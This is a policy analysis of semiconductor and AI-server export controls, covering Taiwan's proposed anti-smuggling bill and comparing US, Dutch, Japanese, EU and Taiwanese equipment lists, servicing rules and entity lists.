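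Article 27-3 would impose up to ten years in prison, with an optional fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. Courts would have to confiscate the proceeds. According to 聯合新聞網, the same penalties would apply to anyone who sends the goods to China through a third place, by resale or by another indirect route.

The clause on roundabout routes would add the most to a simple listing. In the Keelung case, it would cover the 50 servers that allegedly went through Indonesia and the eight that went through Japan and Hong Kong. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a defendant intended the servers to go to China, but the defendant could no longer argue that a shipment to Jakarta was merely an unlicensed export to an unrestricted country.

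The bill's description of the goods is less satisfactory because it names integrated circuits but not computers, which Taiwan's list, like the EU's, puts in a separate category. If the ministry listed only chips, a defendant could argue that a finished server was a different product. The ministry could also list servers, but a court would have to accept that the new article covered them, so naming them in the bill would be safer.

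The proposed fines may also be too low. NT$10 million is roughly $320,000, about the price of the chips in one server at the illustrative price used above. Lin argued at the hearing that fines should rise with the value of the goods, citing the separate American case, which involved servers worth about $2.5 billion. Confiscation would solve part of this problem, because the authorities could take everything the smuggler earned, provided they could find it.

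The trade agency said it respected the legislators' right to propose the bill, which 聯合新聞網 took to mean that the ministry did not oppose it. But the ministry reportedly prefers to act by notice. The two approaches are compatible, since a notice could close the gap quickly and an amendment could later raise the penalties and deal with indirect shipments.

### Costs at home and pressure from China

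An SHTC permit requirement applies to every destination, and most of the servers it would cover are legitimate exports. A badly designed list entry could therefore delay shipments to American cloud companies to catch a few bound for China. Kung told legislators in July that wider controls would affect industry's interests and that several ministries would need to study them.

Taiwan's regulations already contain ways to reduce this burden. A company with an approved internal compliance program can apply for a three-year permit that covers many countries and buyers. The ministry can also waive the permit for such a company's exports to the United States or Japan if the buyer is not on the entity list. So the largest server makers could keep shipping to their main customers with little extra paperwork.

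Smaller companies would find compliance harder, since the ministry says many have no internal compliance program and struggle to recognize a suspicious cross-border sale, according to 聯合新聞網. Three TSMC representatives attended the November hearing but did not speak. Lawyers at the hearing asked for objective, reasonable and predictable controls, so that honest companies would not face unnecessary legal risks.

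The waiver for Japan could also create a risk. Prosecutors say eight of the Keelung servers went to China through Japan, and that customs stopped 56 more on their way there. If the ministry listed AI servers but kept the waiver, approved exporters could send them to Japan without a permit. Smugglers would then have a reason to look for an employee inside an approved company, much as they allegedly did at Nvidia and Super Micro.

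China could retaliate against Taiwanese companies with factories or customers on the mainland. Wang Guo-chen, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, warned them to watch for Chinese national-security reviews and for Chinese rules that forbid compliance with foreign restrictions. But Wang told the hearing that Taiwan should not be afraid of economic coercion. Wang argued that earlier Chinese limits on rare earths had little effect because some Chinese provinces depend on exporting them, and that China now buys few of Taiwan's farm products. Retaliation against electronics companies would test Taiwan more seriously than either example, because many of these companies still manufacture in China.

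Wang also thought the controls were worth their cost. Wang estimated that China's computing power is about a year behind that of the leading countries because its chip technology is five to ten years behind. Liu Meng-chun, of the same institute, expected less. Liu described the bill as a largely declaratory response to American concerns, and said officials could enforce it only as far as possible because the industry is global.

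### Approval by the legislature

The bill and the trade agreement both need approval from the Legislative Yuan, where President Lai Ching-te's party has had no majority since 2024. In June, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警* (廖, 2026) reported scholars' warnings that if the legislature rejects the agreement, the United States might raise tariffs under Section 301 of its 1974 Trade Act, which sets no upper limit on them.

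An American tariff investigation has delayed the vote. The United States is replacing earlier tariffs that lost their legal basis, and in late November it proposed a 15 percent rate for Taiwan, the same as in the agreement. Public comments run until January 5, 2027, and a hearing begins on January 25. According to 聯合新聞網, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said on November 26 that the cabinet would send the agreement to the legislature once the rate was final, which Cheng expected in January or February. The government says the two sides do not need to sign the agreement again, 聯合新聞網 reported in *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*.

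Opposition legislators can hold up the agreement and the ten-year prison terms, but a new list entry does not need their approval. As of its statement of November 17, 2026, the ministry had the authority to add AI servers to the list and to make China a restricted area for them, but had announced neither step.

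## Which chip-making tools does each government control, and at what thresholds?

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all control extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and the more advanced deep ultraviolet ones. American and Dutch thresholds now nearly match for tools on both lists. Most of the remaining differences exist because the US lists more kinds of deposition and etching tools than either ally. Taiwan added 18 items to its list in February 2026, but few are machines for a chip production line.

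### What the tools do

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon wafer and repeats a cycle of steps for each layer. The lists mainly cover five kinds of tool.

*Lithography* machines project a circuit pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan make nearly all of them. In 2019 the two countries had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main types, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

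*Deposition* machines add films of metal or insulator, some only a few atoms thick. The largest suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, is strong in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time.

*Etching* machines remove material wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lead this market.

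*Cleaning* machines take off particles and chemical residue between steps. The main suppliers are Japanese, with SCREEN and Tokyo Electron in front.

*Inspection* machines look for defects and measure whether the layers line up. The American company KLA is the leader, Japan's Lasertec specializes in checking EUV masks, and ASML sells some measuring equipment.

### From one list to three

The US rule of October 2022 created an entry, 3B090, for 11 types of deposition tool. According to CSIS, these tools were used only for advanced production and had no foreign substitute. "Advanced" meant logic chips of the 16-nanometer generation or better, DRAM at 18 nanometers or below, and NAND flash with at least 128 layers. Most other American equipment can make both older and advanced chips, so BIS left it out of the entry and restricted sales based on which chips the receiving factory made. For example,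 SMIC's 28-nanometer plants could still buy such equipment, but its 14-nanometer plants could not.

American companies had reason to worry about being replaced. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace American tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In late January 2023 the US, Japanese and Dutch governments reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding" and which was not published, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed two parts of it: Japan and the Netherlands would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from filling orders that American companies had to turn down.

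Japan published its rules on May 23, 2023, and they took effect on July 23. METI counted 23 new items: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. The government said it was not aligning with the American measures, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Japan's list did differ from the American entry, which at that time covered only deposition.

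The Japanese controls apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out. Exports to China need individual permission, while 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, qualify for simpler procedures, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Japanese law has no general control on re-exports. If a Japanese machine goes to one of the 42 and its owner later sells it to China, Japan can rely only on the exporter's voluntary promise to report the resale, and CSIS notes that METI cannot punish an exporter who breaks it.

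The Dutch rules took effect on September 1, 2023. They were published in the government gazette as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), with six equipment entries: lithography machines, two kinds of deposition tool, machines for epitaxy (growing crystalline silicon films), EUV pellicles (thin membranes that keep dust off a mask), and equipment for making the pellicles. The government expected 24 license applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards.

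In October 2023 BIS replaced 3B090 with a longer list of tools under two existing entries, 3B001 for production and 3B002 for inspection. The change added types of tool that Japan and the Netherlands had begun to control that summer.

In the next round, the Dutch extended their lithography entry on September 7, 2024, and Japan's revisions took effect the following day. METI adjusted the thresholds or other specifications of seven of its 23 items, citing other countries' controls and the need for a level playing field. Going by the item codes in METI's 2023 summary, four of the seven cover deposition, two cleaning and one lithography.

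In December 2024 BIS added two more entries, 3B993 and 3B994, and gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of the changes, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). Entry 3B993 is partly a second tier below 3B001. For example, one paragraph of 3B001 covers machines that deposit insulating film in gaps less than 35 nanometers wide, while a paragraph of 3B993 covers similar machines for gaps of up to 70 nanometers, with looser limits on the film's electrical properties.

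Six weeks later the Dutch government published another extension, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), which took effect on April 1, 2025. It added seven kinds of deposition tool, two kinds of cleaning tool, two kinds of inspection or measuring tool, and software for designing deep ultraviolet masks. All seven deposition entries follow paragraphs of the American list almost word for word, including the two-tier limits on gap width. The official explanation cites "the latest technological insights" without mentioning the United States.

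### Later changes in the Netherlands and Japan

On November 15, 2025, much of the Dutch national list became EU law. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) has a table for converting old licenses to the new EU codes. Five equipment entries moved from the Dutch chip-tool regulation to the EU list, including the more precise immersion scanners, the epitaxy machines and EUV pellicles. The rest stayed on the national list, in a series of codes that begins with 3B801.

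The same table shows that the Netherlands already had national entries, 3A901.a.16 and 4A907, for the AI chips and servers that the EU listed that month. Dutch exporters of such hardware therefore needed a license before companies elsewhere in the EU did.

Japan added metal 3D printers and cryogenic coolers to its export control list effective May 28, 2025, according to METI. In December 2024, Japan did not qualify for License Exception IEC on either product.

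Japan's changes of February 14, 2026, added no chip-making tools but reworded the entry for AI chips. The entry now covers any chip with at least one digital processor and a TPP of 6,000 or more, the same TPP threshold as in the EU's 2025 entry. Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips are therefore on Japan's list. The earlier wording also required the chip to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. METI's summary of the revision includes no matching entry for complete servers.

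### A worked example: ASML's older immersion scanners

An immersion scanner shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light from a wider angle, which produces finer patterns. Export controls divide ASML's immersion scanners into two groups: the NXT:2000i and later models, and the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

The American and Dutch entries apply two tests. The first concerns the smallest feature the machine can print:

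Minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens can use, and K is a constant that the regulation sets. A machine may need a license if the result is 45 nanometers or less.

The value of K determines whether the entry covers immersion scanners. The Wassenaar list uses 0.35. ASML's immersion scanners have a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometers, so the Wassenaar entry doesn't cover them. The 2023 Dutch rule and the later American one use 0.25, which gives 35.7 nanometers for the same scanners. A typical dry scanner has the same wavelength but an aperture of 0.93, which gives 51.9 nanometers even with the lower K, so it is still not covered.

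The second test concerns overlay, the error in lining up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters for advanced chips because an immersion scanner cannot print their finest lines in one exposure. The factory has to divide the pattern among two or more exposures, and any misalignment makes some of the gaps between lines too narrow. If the gaps should be 20 nanometers wide, an error of 1.5 nanometers takes up 7.5 percent of the gap and an error of 2.4 nanometers 12 percent.

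The Dutch rule of 2023 covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less. That included the NXT:2000i but not the NXT:1980i, which ASML rates at about 1.6. The NXT:1980i is a generation older and its overlay is a few tenths of a nanometer larger, but SMIC could still use it with repeated exposures to make advanced 7-nanometer chips.

In October 2023 BIS added a second band, for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometers. ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, so BIS used the *de minimis* rule to control them. It set the limit on American content at zero for scanners in the new band if they were going to a factory making advanced chips. Any controlled American part then brought such a scanner under US controls, and ASML makes the light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines in San Diego.

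The zero limit does not apply to machines that the exporting country lists itself. The Dutch list covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less, which left out the NXT:1980i, so from November 2023 ASML needed an American license to ship one to an advanced Chinese factory.

The Dutch government then extended its list to 2.40 nanometers through the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024). This met the condition in the American exception, and ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead of BIS for licenses to export these machines.

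| ASML scanner and customer in China | September 2023 | From November 2023 | From September 7, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i or later, any factory | Dutch license | Dutch license | Dutch license |
| NXT:1970i or 1980i, advanced factory | No license | US license | Dutch license |
| NXT:1970i or 1980i, other factory | No license | No license | Dutch license |

The last row shows that the Dutch rule moved licensing from the US to the Netherlands and also extended it to more sales. The Dutch requirement depends only on the machine, whereas the American one also depended on what the factory made. A Chinese company making simple 28-nanometer chips could buy an NXT:1980i without any license in early 2024, but by the end of that year the sale needed Dutch approval, which the government could grant or refuse.

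In an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, Dutch ministers told parliament that they now considered the older machines relevant to advanced chips. The government expected the change to produce only nine license applications at first and five a year after that. The rule took effect the day after publication, whereas companies had two months' notice in 2023.

Japan apparently never had this gap, because its list had covered the machines in question since July 2023, before BIS added its second band.

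There is a smaller gap within the EU. Since November 2025 the EU list has included the more precise scanners, so every member state requires a license to export them, but the older ones are still only on the Dutch list. Moving a machine from the Netherlands to Germany does not count as an export, so a German factory could buy an NXT:1980i without a license and later resell it to China. EU law would let Germany require a license for that resale based on the Dutch entry, but the EU list would not oblige it to.

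### The lists compared

The next table compares the American list of August 2026 with the Dutch and EU entries of November 2025 and Japan's 23 items. The counts of tool types are only a rough guide, because one government may use three entries for what another covers in one. The last two columns compare the American and Dutch controls, whose wording is closest.

| Tool | United States | Netherlands, including the EU list | Japan | Missing from the Dutch side | Different threshold |
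|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 3B001.f.1.a | 3B001.f.1.a | Listed | Nothing | None |
| Immersion scanners | 3B001.f.1.b and 3B993.f.1 | 3B501.f.1.b and 3B801.f.6 | Listed | Nothing | None since September 2024 |
| Scanner upgrades | 3B001.f.6, 3B993.f.3 and f.4 | 3B801.f.7 | No separate category | Kits that improve resolution and overlay | Speed gain of over 1% (US) or at least 1% (Dutch) |
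| Deposition | 22 types | 9 types | 11 types | Cobalt tools, among others | None found in shared types |
| Etching | 8 types | 2 types | 3 types | Deep etching for memory and for vertical connections | None found in shared types |
| Plasma doping | 3B993.b.1 | None | No category | The whole item | Not applicable |
| Cleaning | 3B001.p and others | 2 types | 3 types | Wet cleaning of single wafers with special drying | None found in shared types |
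| Inspection | 3B002.c and others | 2 types | 1 type | EUV mask inspection | None found in shared types |

The Dutch and American thresholds match closely because the Dutch government has repeatedly adjusted its own. Its 2023 entry for one kind of atomic layer deposition tool covered machines whose chemical container was designed to work above 45°C. The American entry starts at 30°C, so a machine designed for 40°C was only on the American list. The Dutch lowered their threshold to 30°C in September 2024. The Dutch epitaxy entry originally covered only machines with several chambers that kept the wafer in a vacuum or inert gas between steps. The April 2025 version dropped that condition, as the American entry already had.

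The Dutch and EU lists have no equivalent of the US paragraphs on cobalt, a metal that some chipmakers use for the finest wiring. They also omit the tools in 3B993.c, which etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Makers of long-term memory need such holes to connect the stacked layers in their chips. The EU revised its list again in November 2026 and may have closed some of these gaps.

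An omission from a country's control list matters only if a company in that country can sell the missing tool. The Dutch government says its controls cover specific equipment that very few Dutch companies make, and its deposition and epitaxy entries closely match ASM International's products. The American list also covers machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating for EUV lithography. Japanese companies dominate the market for these machines, so it makes little difference if the Dutch list omits the machines.

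That argument is weaker over a longer period. CSIS warned in 2023 that American controls could make it worthwhile for Dutch and Japanese companies to develop tools they had never found profitable to make, because their American competitors could no longer sell in China. If a Dutch company began making etching machines for memory chips, the Dutch government could not require a license for them under its list until it added an entry.

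The American and Dutch lists also differ on upgrade kits. A scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nanometers is just outside all the thresholds. The American list covers certain products that would improve its resolution and bring its overlay within the limit. The Dutch list covers parts designed for scanners that are already controlled and products that make those scanners faster, but not kits that would bring an uncontrolled scanner within the thresholds.

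The American list also includes older equipment, but with much lighter conditions. Entry 3B991 covers lithography machines that can print patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometers, a size chipmakers got below around 1980. These machines are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves require a license for China. To restrict them, the United States relies on its rules about particular factories and customers, and its allies mostly lack such rules.

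### Taiwan's 18 items

Taiwan's additions of February 11, 2026, fall into three groups: advanced 3D printers, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. The ministry's examples from the semiconductor group were CMOS chips, low-temperature cooling systems, scanning electron microscopes and low-temperature wafer probers, according to the Taipei Times.

None of these is a lithography, deposition, etching or cleaning machine. The cooling systems, probers and chips are mainly for quantum computers, many of which work only near absolute zero. The American entry for probers, 3B904, covers machines that test wafers at 4.5 kelvin (about −269°C) or below. The American entry for microscopes, 3B903, includes those for recovering the design of a finished chip, but excludes those that accept the standard wafer carriers normally used on production lines.

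All the other lists have similar items, as the table shows. The American, EU and Japanese columns give either the control's code or the date it took effect.

| Item on Taiwan's list | United States | EU, including the Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 3D printers | 2B910 | 2B510 | May 2025 |
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 | September 2024 |
| Low-temperature CMOS chips | 3A901 | 3A501.a.15 | September 2024 |
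| Low-temperature cooling systems | 3A904 | 3A504 | May 2025 |
| Scanning electron microscopes for chips | 3B903 | 3B503 | September 2024 |

The control on wafer probers matches US entry 3B904 and EU entry 3B504. The Netherlands also acted early on metal 3D printers, controlling them nationally under the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatscourant, 2024) a year before the EU did.

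*Taiwan SHTC List* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese seller of compliance software, also lists EUV masks, tools for inspecting or repairing them, amplifiers for quantum computers, and some packaging tools in the semiconductor group. The guide is not fully reliable, because several of its American codes are wrong. For instance, it puts the electron microscopes under 3B002, but BIS lists them under 3B903. If Taiwan did add EUV masks, they would match American entry 3B001.q, but the masks are of little use to a Chinese factory without an EUV scanner.

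Taiwan seems to have adopted the group of new technologies that the United States, Japan and several European countries began to control in 2024, but not the American entries aimed at Chinese chip factories. Neither account of the 18 items mentions immersion scanners, atomic layer deposition or epitaxy machines, although the EU had added all three to its list three months earlier. Taiwan's additions also include no evident counterpart to the American entries for advanced etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

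Taiwan's older rule for China, which covers 12 categories of wafer-processing equipment, fills part of this gap. A Taiwanese company may need a permit to send an etching machine directly to Shanghai even if the machine matches none of the new entries. The rule does not cover a sale of the same machine to a buyer in Malaysia, who could then resell it to China.

The February additions could still help Taiwanese exporters in their dealings with the United States. License Exception IEC covers products such as quantum computers, 3D printers and low-temperature equipment, so Taiwan, which did not qualify in December 2024, now has a case for inclusion. Its case for exemption from the American rule on advanced foreign-made tools is weaker, because exemption would require equivalent controls on the production machines that the 18 items leave out.

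## What can allied companies still sell or do in China once an item is listed?

A Dutch or Japanese company can sell a listed machine to China if its government grants a license. It can also, mostly without a license, service machines already in advanced Chinese chip factories, sell those factories unlisted goods and supply many parts to Chinese toolmakers. An American company needs a license for nearly all of this and can often expect a refusal. These differences would remain even if every government adopted the same list.

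The table compares companies from the three countries that lead the market for chip-making tools. The Dutch and Japanese columns cover only those countries' own laws. A Dutch or Japanese company may also need a US license, for example to ship an American-made part.

| Business in China | American company | Dutch company | Japanese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a listed machine to an advanced factory | License, usually refused | License, decided case by case | License, decided case by case |
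| Send an engineer to service a machine there | License | No license | No license |
| Sell unlisted goods to an advanced factory | License | No license unless for weapons or military use | No license unless for weapons |
| Sell unlisted parts to a Chinese toolmaker | License for many parts | No license unless for weapons or military use | No license unless for weapons |
| Sell unlisted goods to Huawei | License | No license unless for weapons or military use | No license unless for weapons |

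### Two ways to judge an application

Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Dutch officials don't start with that expectation. According to Allen and Goldston, Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in April 2023 that officials consider the product's properties, its intended use, the buyer and the destination. If ASML applied to send the same scanner to two Chinese factories, one making 28-nanometer chips for cars and the other making AI processors, Dutch officials could approve the first sale and refuse the second.

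A country-neutral policy can still be strict toward China, because the destination is one of the factors in each licensing decision. But it gives the United States no assurance about the outcome. The Dutch government has kept to this approach, and in November 2026 it still preferred case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

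Listing an item under EU law does not by itself block its sale to China either. Allen and Goldston note that a member state could approve every application it receives for a listed item.

US policy can also change. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. An ally that had copied the earlier policy for those chips would now be stricter than the United States.

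Sales figures give only a rough idea of how much licensing differences matter. In October 2025 a US House committee reported that five leading toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. It found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). China's share of ASML's sales of advanced immersion scanners rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

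Those figures do not show how many sales the Dutch government licensed. ASML's older immersion scanners needed no Dutch license until September 2024, so a gap in the Dutch list may explain much of the increase. The committee also found that five restricted Chinese companies, including SMIC, were among the top 30 customers of all five toolmakers, three of which are American. American controls also allowed large sales, because the restrictions depended on the type of tool and on what each factory made.

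### Who can service a machine in a Chinese factory?

Chinese factories have at least 340 deep ultraviolet lithography machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times article *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Stopping new sales does not affect these machines, but they need constant upkeep.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, prevent breakdowns and replace parts, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. For example, when the laser that produces a lithography machine's light wears out, an ASML engineer replaces it, usually with one from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ASML also supplies software updates, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

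American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot do this work in factories known to make advanced chips. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron can, even on models they could no longer sell to the same factory.

An engineer who lives in Shanghai and recalibrates a scanner there normally exports nothing, so the Dutch and Japanese lists do not apply. Shipping a spare part from the Netherlands is an export, however, so the Dutch government can restrict some servicing by refusing licenses for listed parts, although it has no general control over the engineers' work.

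Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025 that the Dutch government had allegedly declined to renew ASML's license to service its machines in China and supply spare parts. ChinaTalk and IO+ both describe ASML's servicing in China as continuing in 2026. If the government did refuse, it may have reversed its decision, or the refusal may have covered only some machines.

Experts disagree about how long the machines would keep working without support from their makers. Some of those cited by ChinaTalk expect all the machines to stop within a year, while IO+ forecasts only that the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

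ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most engineers who service the machines are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them if the foreign companies left. However, specialized maintenance sometimes requires staff from the Netherlands. Parts would be harder to replace, although a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorized copies of other parts are common in the industry.

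The closest precedent for a complete allied withdrawal is American toolmakers' withdrawal from advanced Chinese factories after October 2022. SMIC still made the advanced chips in the phone that Huawei launched in 2023. But this is weak evidence that Chinese factories could manage without any allied support, because SMIC could still get Dutch and Japanese help, and China has no proven substitute for ASML's immersion scanners. The MATCH Act would be much harder for the Chinese factories it covers to withstand, because it would stop allied companies from servicing their machines.

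### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers' share of chip-making tool sales in China grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to figures from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times. Their machines contain some foreign parts. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports used to build chip-making tools in China, so an American supplier may need a license for a part that it could otherwise ship there freely.

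The 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands included no such control. According to Allen and Goldston, Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to export goods and services that their American competitors could not.

Suppose a Chinese company is building an etching machine and needs vacuum valves and a power supply. If neither is on Japan's list, a Japanese company can normally sell both without a license, even if Japan would require one for the finished machine. To restrict these sales, Japan would have to list the parts or introduce a control based on their use. Matching the American entries for etching machines would not be enough.

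In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior American officials had asked the German government to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical components for advanced chip production to China, and that Germany was reluctant to act. Optics matter more than most parts because Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. According to ChinaTalk, their etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level advanced chips require, though the toolmakers would struggle to build enough of them quickly.

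### Goods on nobody's list

A chip factory also buys pumps, chemicals, robots and older tools that no government lists or that are only lightly controlled. The United States restricts these goods according to their use, so an exporter needs a license for any item subject to US law if it knows the item will help produce advanced chips in China.

This control was a major change when BIS introduced it in October 2022, because earlier American controls on the use of unlisted goods had mainly concerned weapons. Allied controls on the use of unlisted goods still mainly concern weapons, and Japan expanded its controls in October 2025 to cover more exports connected with conventional weapons. No allied rule covers a commercial chip factory merely because its chips are advanced.

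If an American and a Japanese company offer the same unlisted pump to a factory that makes 7-nanometer AI processors, the American company needs a license. The Japanese company doesn't, unless its government tells it to apply for one or it has reason to think the pump will be used for weapons.

A use-based control is easier to keep up to date than a list. BIS changed its definition of an advanced chip in December 2024 and again in January 2025, and each change applied to every pump and chemical at once. A government that relies on a list has to identify each product and write an entry for it.

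The American approach is weak because it relies on the exporter knowing what the factory makes. A Chinese company can order equipment for a plant making older chips and then use it in an advanced one. Dutch controls on immersion scanners avoid this problem by requiring a license whatever the factory makes. The House committee wanted the United States to move in the same direction and recommended controls on all equipment going to China that can make advanced chips, AFP reported.

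### Rules for a country's own engineers

In October 2022, BIS used an existing rule to restrict American engineers and companies that support advanced chip production in China. The rule required Americans to get a license before helping anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, and BIS declared that support for advanced chip production could amount to such help.

Japan and the Netherlands also control weapons-related services, but according to Allen and Goldston, neither country counts chip production as one. An ally could try to adopt the American interpretation, but its courts might find the connection between chip production and weapons too remote.

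In October 2023 BIS narrowed the American rule by exempting individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a group of friendly countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. An American engineer at ASML can therefore do the same work as a Dutch colleague under this rule. The rule still binds American companies themselves and Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers.

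Taiwan's export-control law does not cover services, but other Taiwanese laws restrict engineers. In June 2022 the government announced that people working on the most sensitive technologies would need official review before traveling to China. These technologies include methods for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. Taiwan also prosecutes engineers who take trade secrets to Chinese companies.

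But engineers can help a Chinese company without traveling. A 2024 study by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a think tank funded by the Taiwanese government, found that engineers in Taiwan had worked remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain. According to Allen and Goldston, their help enabled Bitmain to develop controlled AI chips, which Taiwanese companies made and packaged.

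### Lists of named companies

A government can also restrict exports to a particular customer, whatever the product. The American Entity List has included Huawei since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory chipmaker YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Anyone sending these companies goods subject to US law needs a license. BIS sets a review policy for each company. When it listed SMIC, it applied a presumption of denial only to items needed specifically for chips at 10 nanometers or below, and said it would review other applications case by case.

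The list does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to include any company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip factory and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the factory. BIS suspended the rule that November and later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

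BIS also stopped adding companies for about a year after October 2025. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a committee of US agencies had approved listings for the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 others, but the government held them back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), BIS resumed in November 2026 with the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six others. It cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users.

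An exporter may need a permit for almost anything it sends to a company on Taiwan's list, even a USB drive or a printed circuit board, according to The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment*. The June 10, 2025, update added Huawei, SMIC and 599 other companies, organizations and people. Earlier statements that no American ally lists such companies are therefore out of date. A researcher at DSET told Liu that Taiwan was the second place, after the United States, to list Huawei and SMIC publicly.

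The listing had little immediate effect on TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. It matters more for goods that American law does not cover, which Taiwanese suppliers could previously sell to Huawei freely. But selling them without a permit normally leads only to an administrative penalty.

A list of names also does little to stop an unlisted intermediary from buying for a listed company. In 2024 a research company found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor. The Chinese company Sophgo had apparently ordered it, and the United States did not list Sophgo until January 2025.

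Japan's End User List warns exporters about foreign organizations that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, missiles or, since October 2025, conventional weapons. It named 835 organizations as of that month, and METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) states that it is "not an embargo list". An exporter to a listed organization must apply for a license unless the goods will clearly not be used for such weapons. A Japanese company could therefore sell to a listed chipmaker without a license if the goods would clearly only help make chips for phones.

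The EU has no equivalent list for export controls, and its sanctions on named companies require the agreement of all member states. The Netherlands can refuse to license the sale of a listed machine to SMIC, but that refusal does not affect SMIC's purchases of unlisted goods.

### How closely does Taiwan follow the American list?

DSET published a comparison of the lists on August 28, 2026. Its author, Wang Tsai-yi, counted 1,490 entities that were on both the American and Taiwanese lists at the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Wang also calculated how many of the American additions Taiwan had matched:

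Share matched (%) = US-listed entities also on Taiwan's list ÷ US-listed entities × 100

The share was 55.36 percent for American additions from 2018 to 2025 and 79.7 percent for those from 2023 to 2025. Wang found that the two governments' listings began to align closely in 2022, and linked the change to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Taiwan's growing importance in supply chains. Of the 1,204 entities that both had added since 2018, 82 percent were Chinese or Russian. By the same calculation, Japan's list overlaps with the American list by only about 7 percent.

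The percentage of overlap depends on which list is the denominator. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* put Taiwan's list at more than 10,800 entries by September 2025, so the 1,490 shared entities make up less than 14 percent of that list. Taiwan draws mainly on lists from the UN Security Council and friendly governments, and many of the names have nothing to do with chips. In *Taiwan's Screening List vs Japan's*, Hamamoto (2026) sorted the August 2026 list by address and found 3,543 entries in Russia and 1,356 in China and Hong Kong. These numbers are approximate because Hamamoto could not assign 27 percent of the entries to a country.

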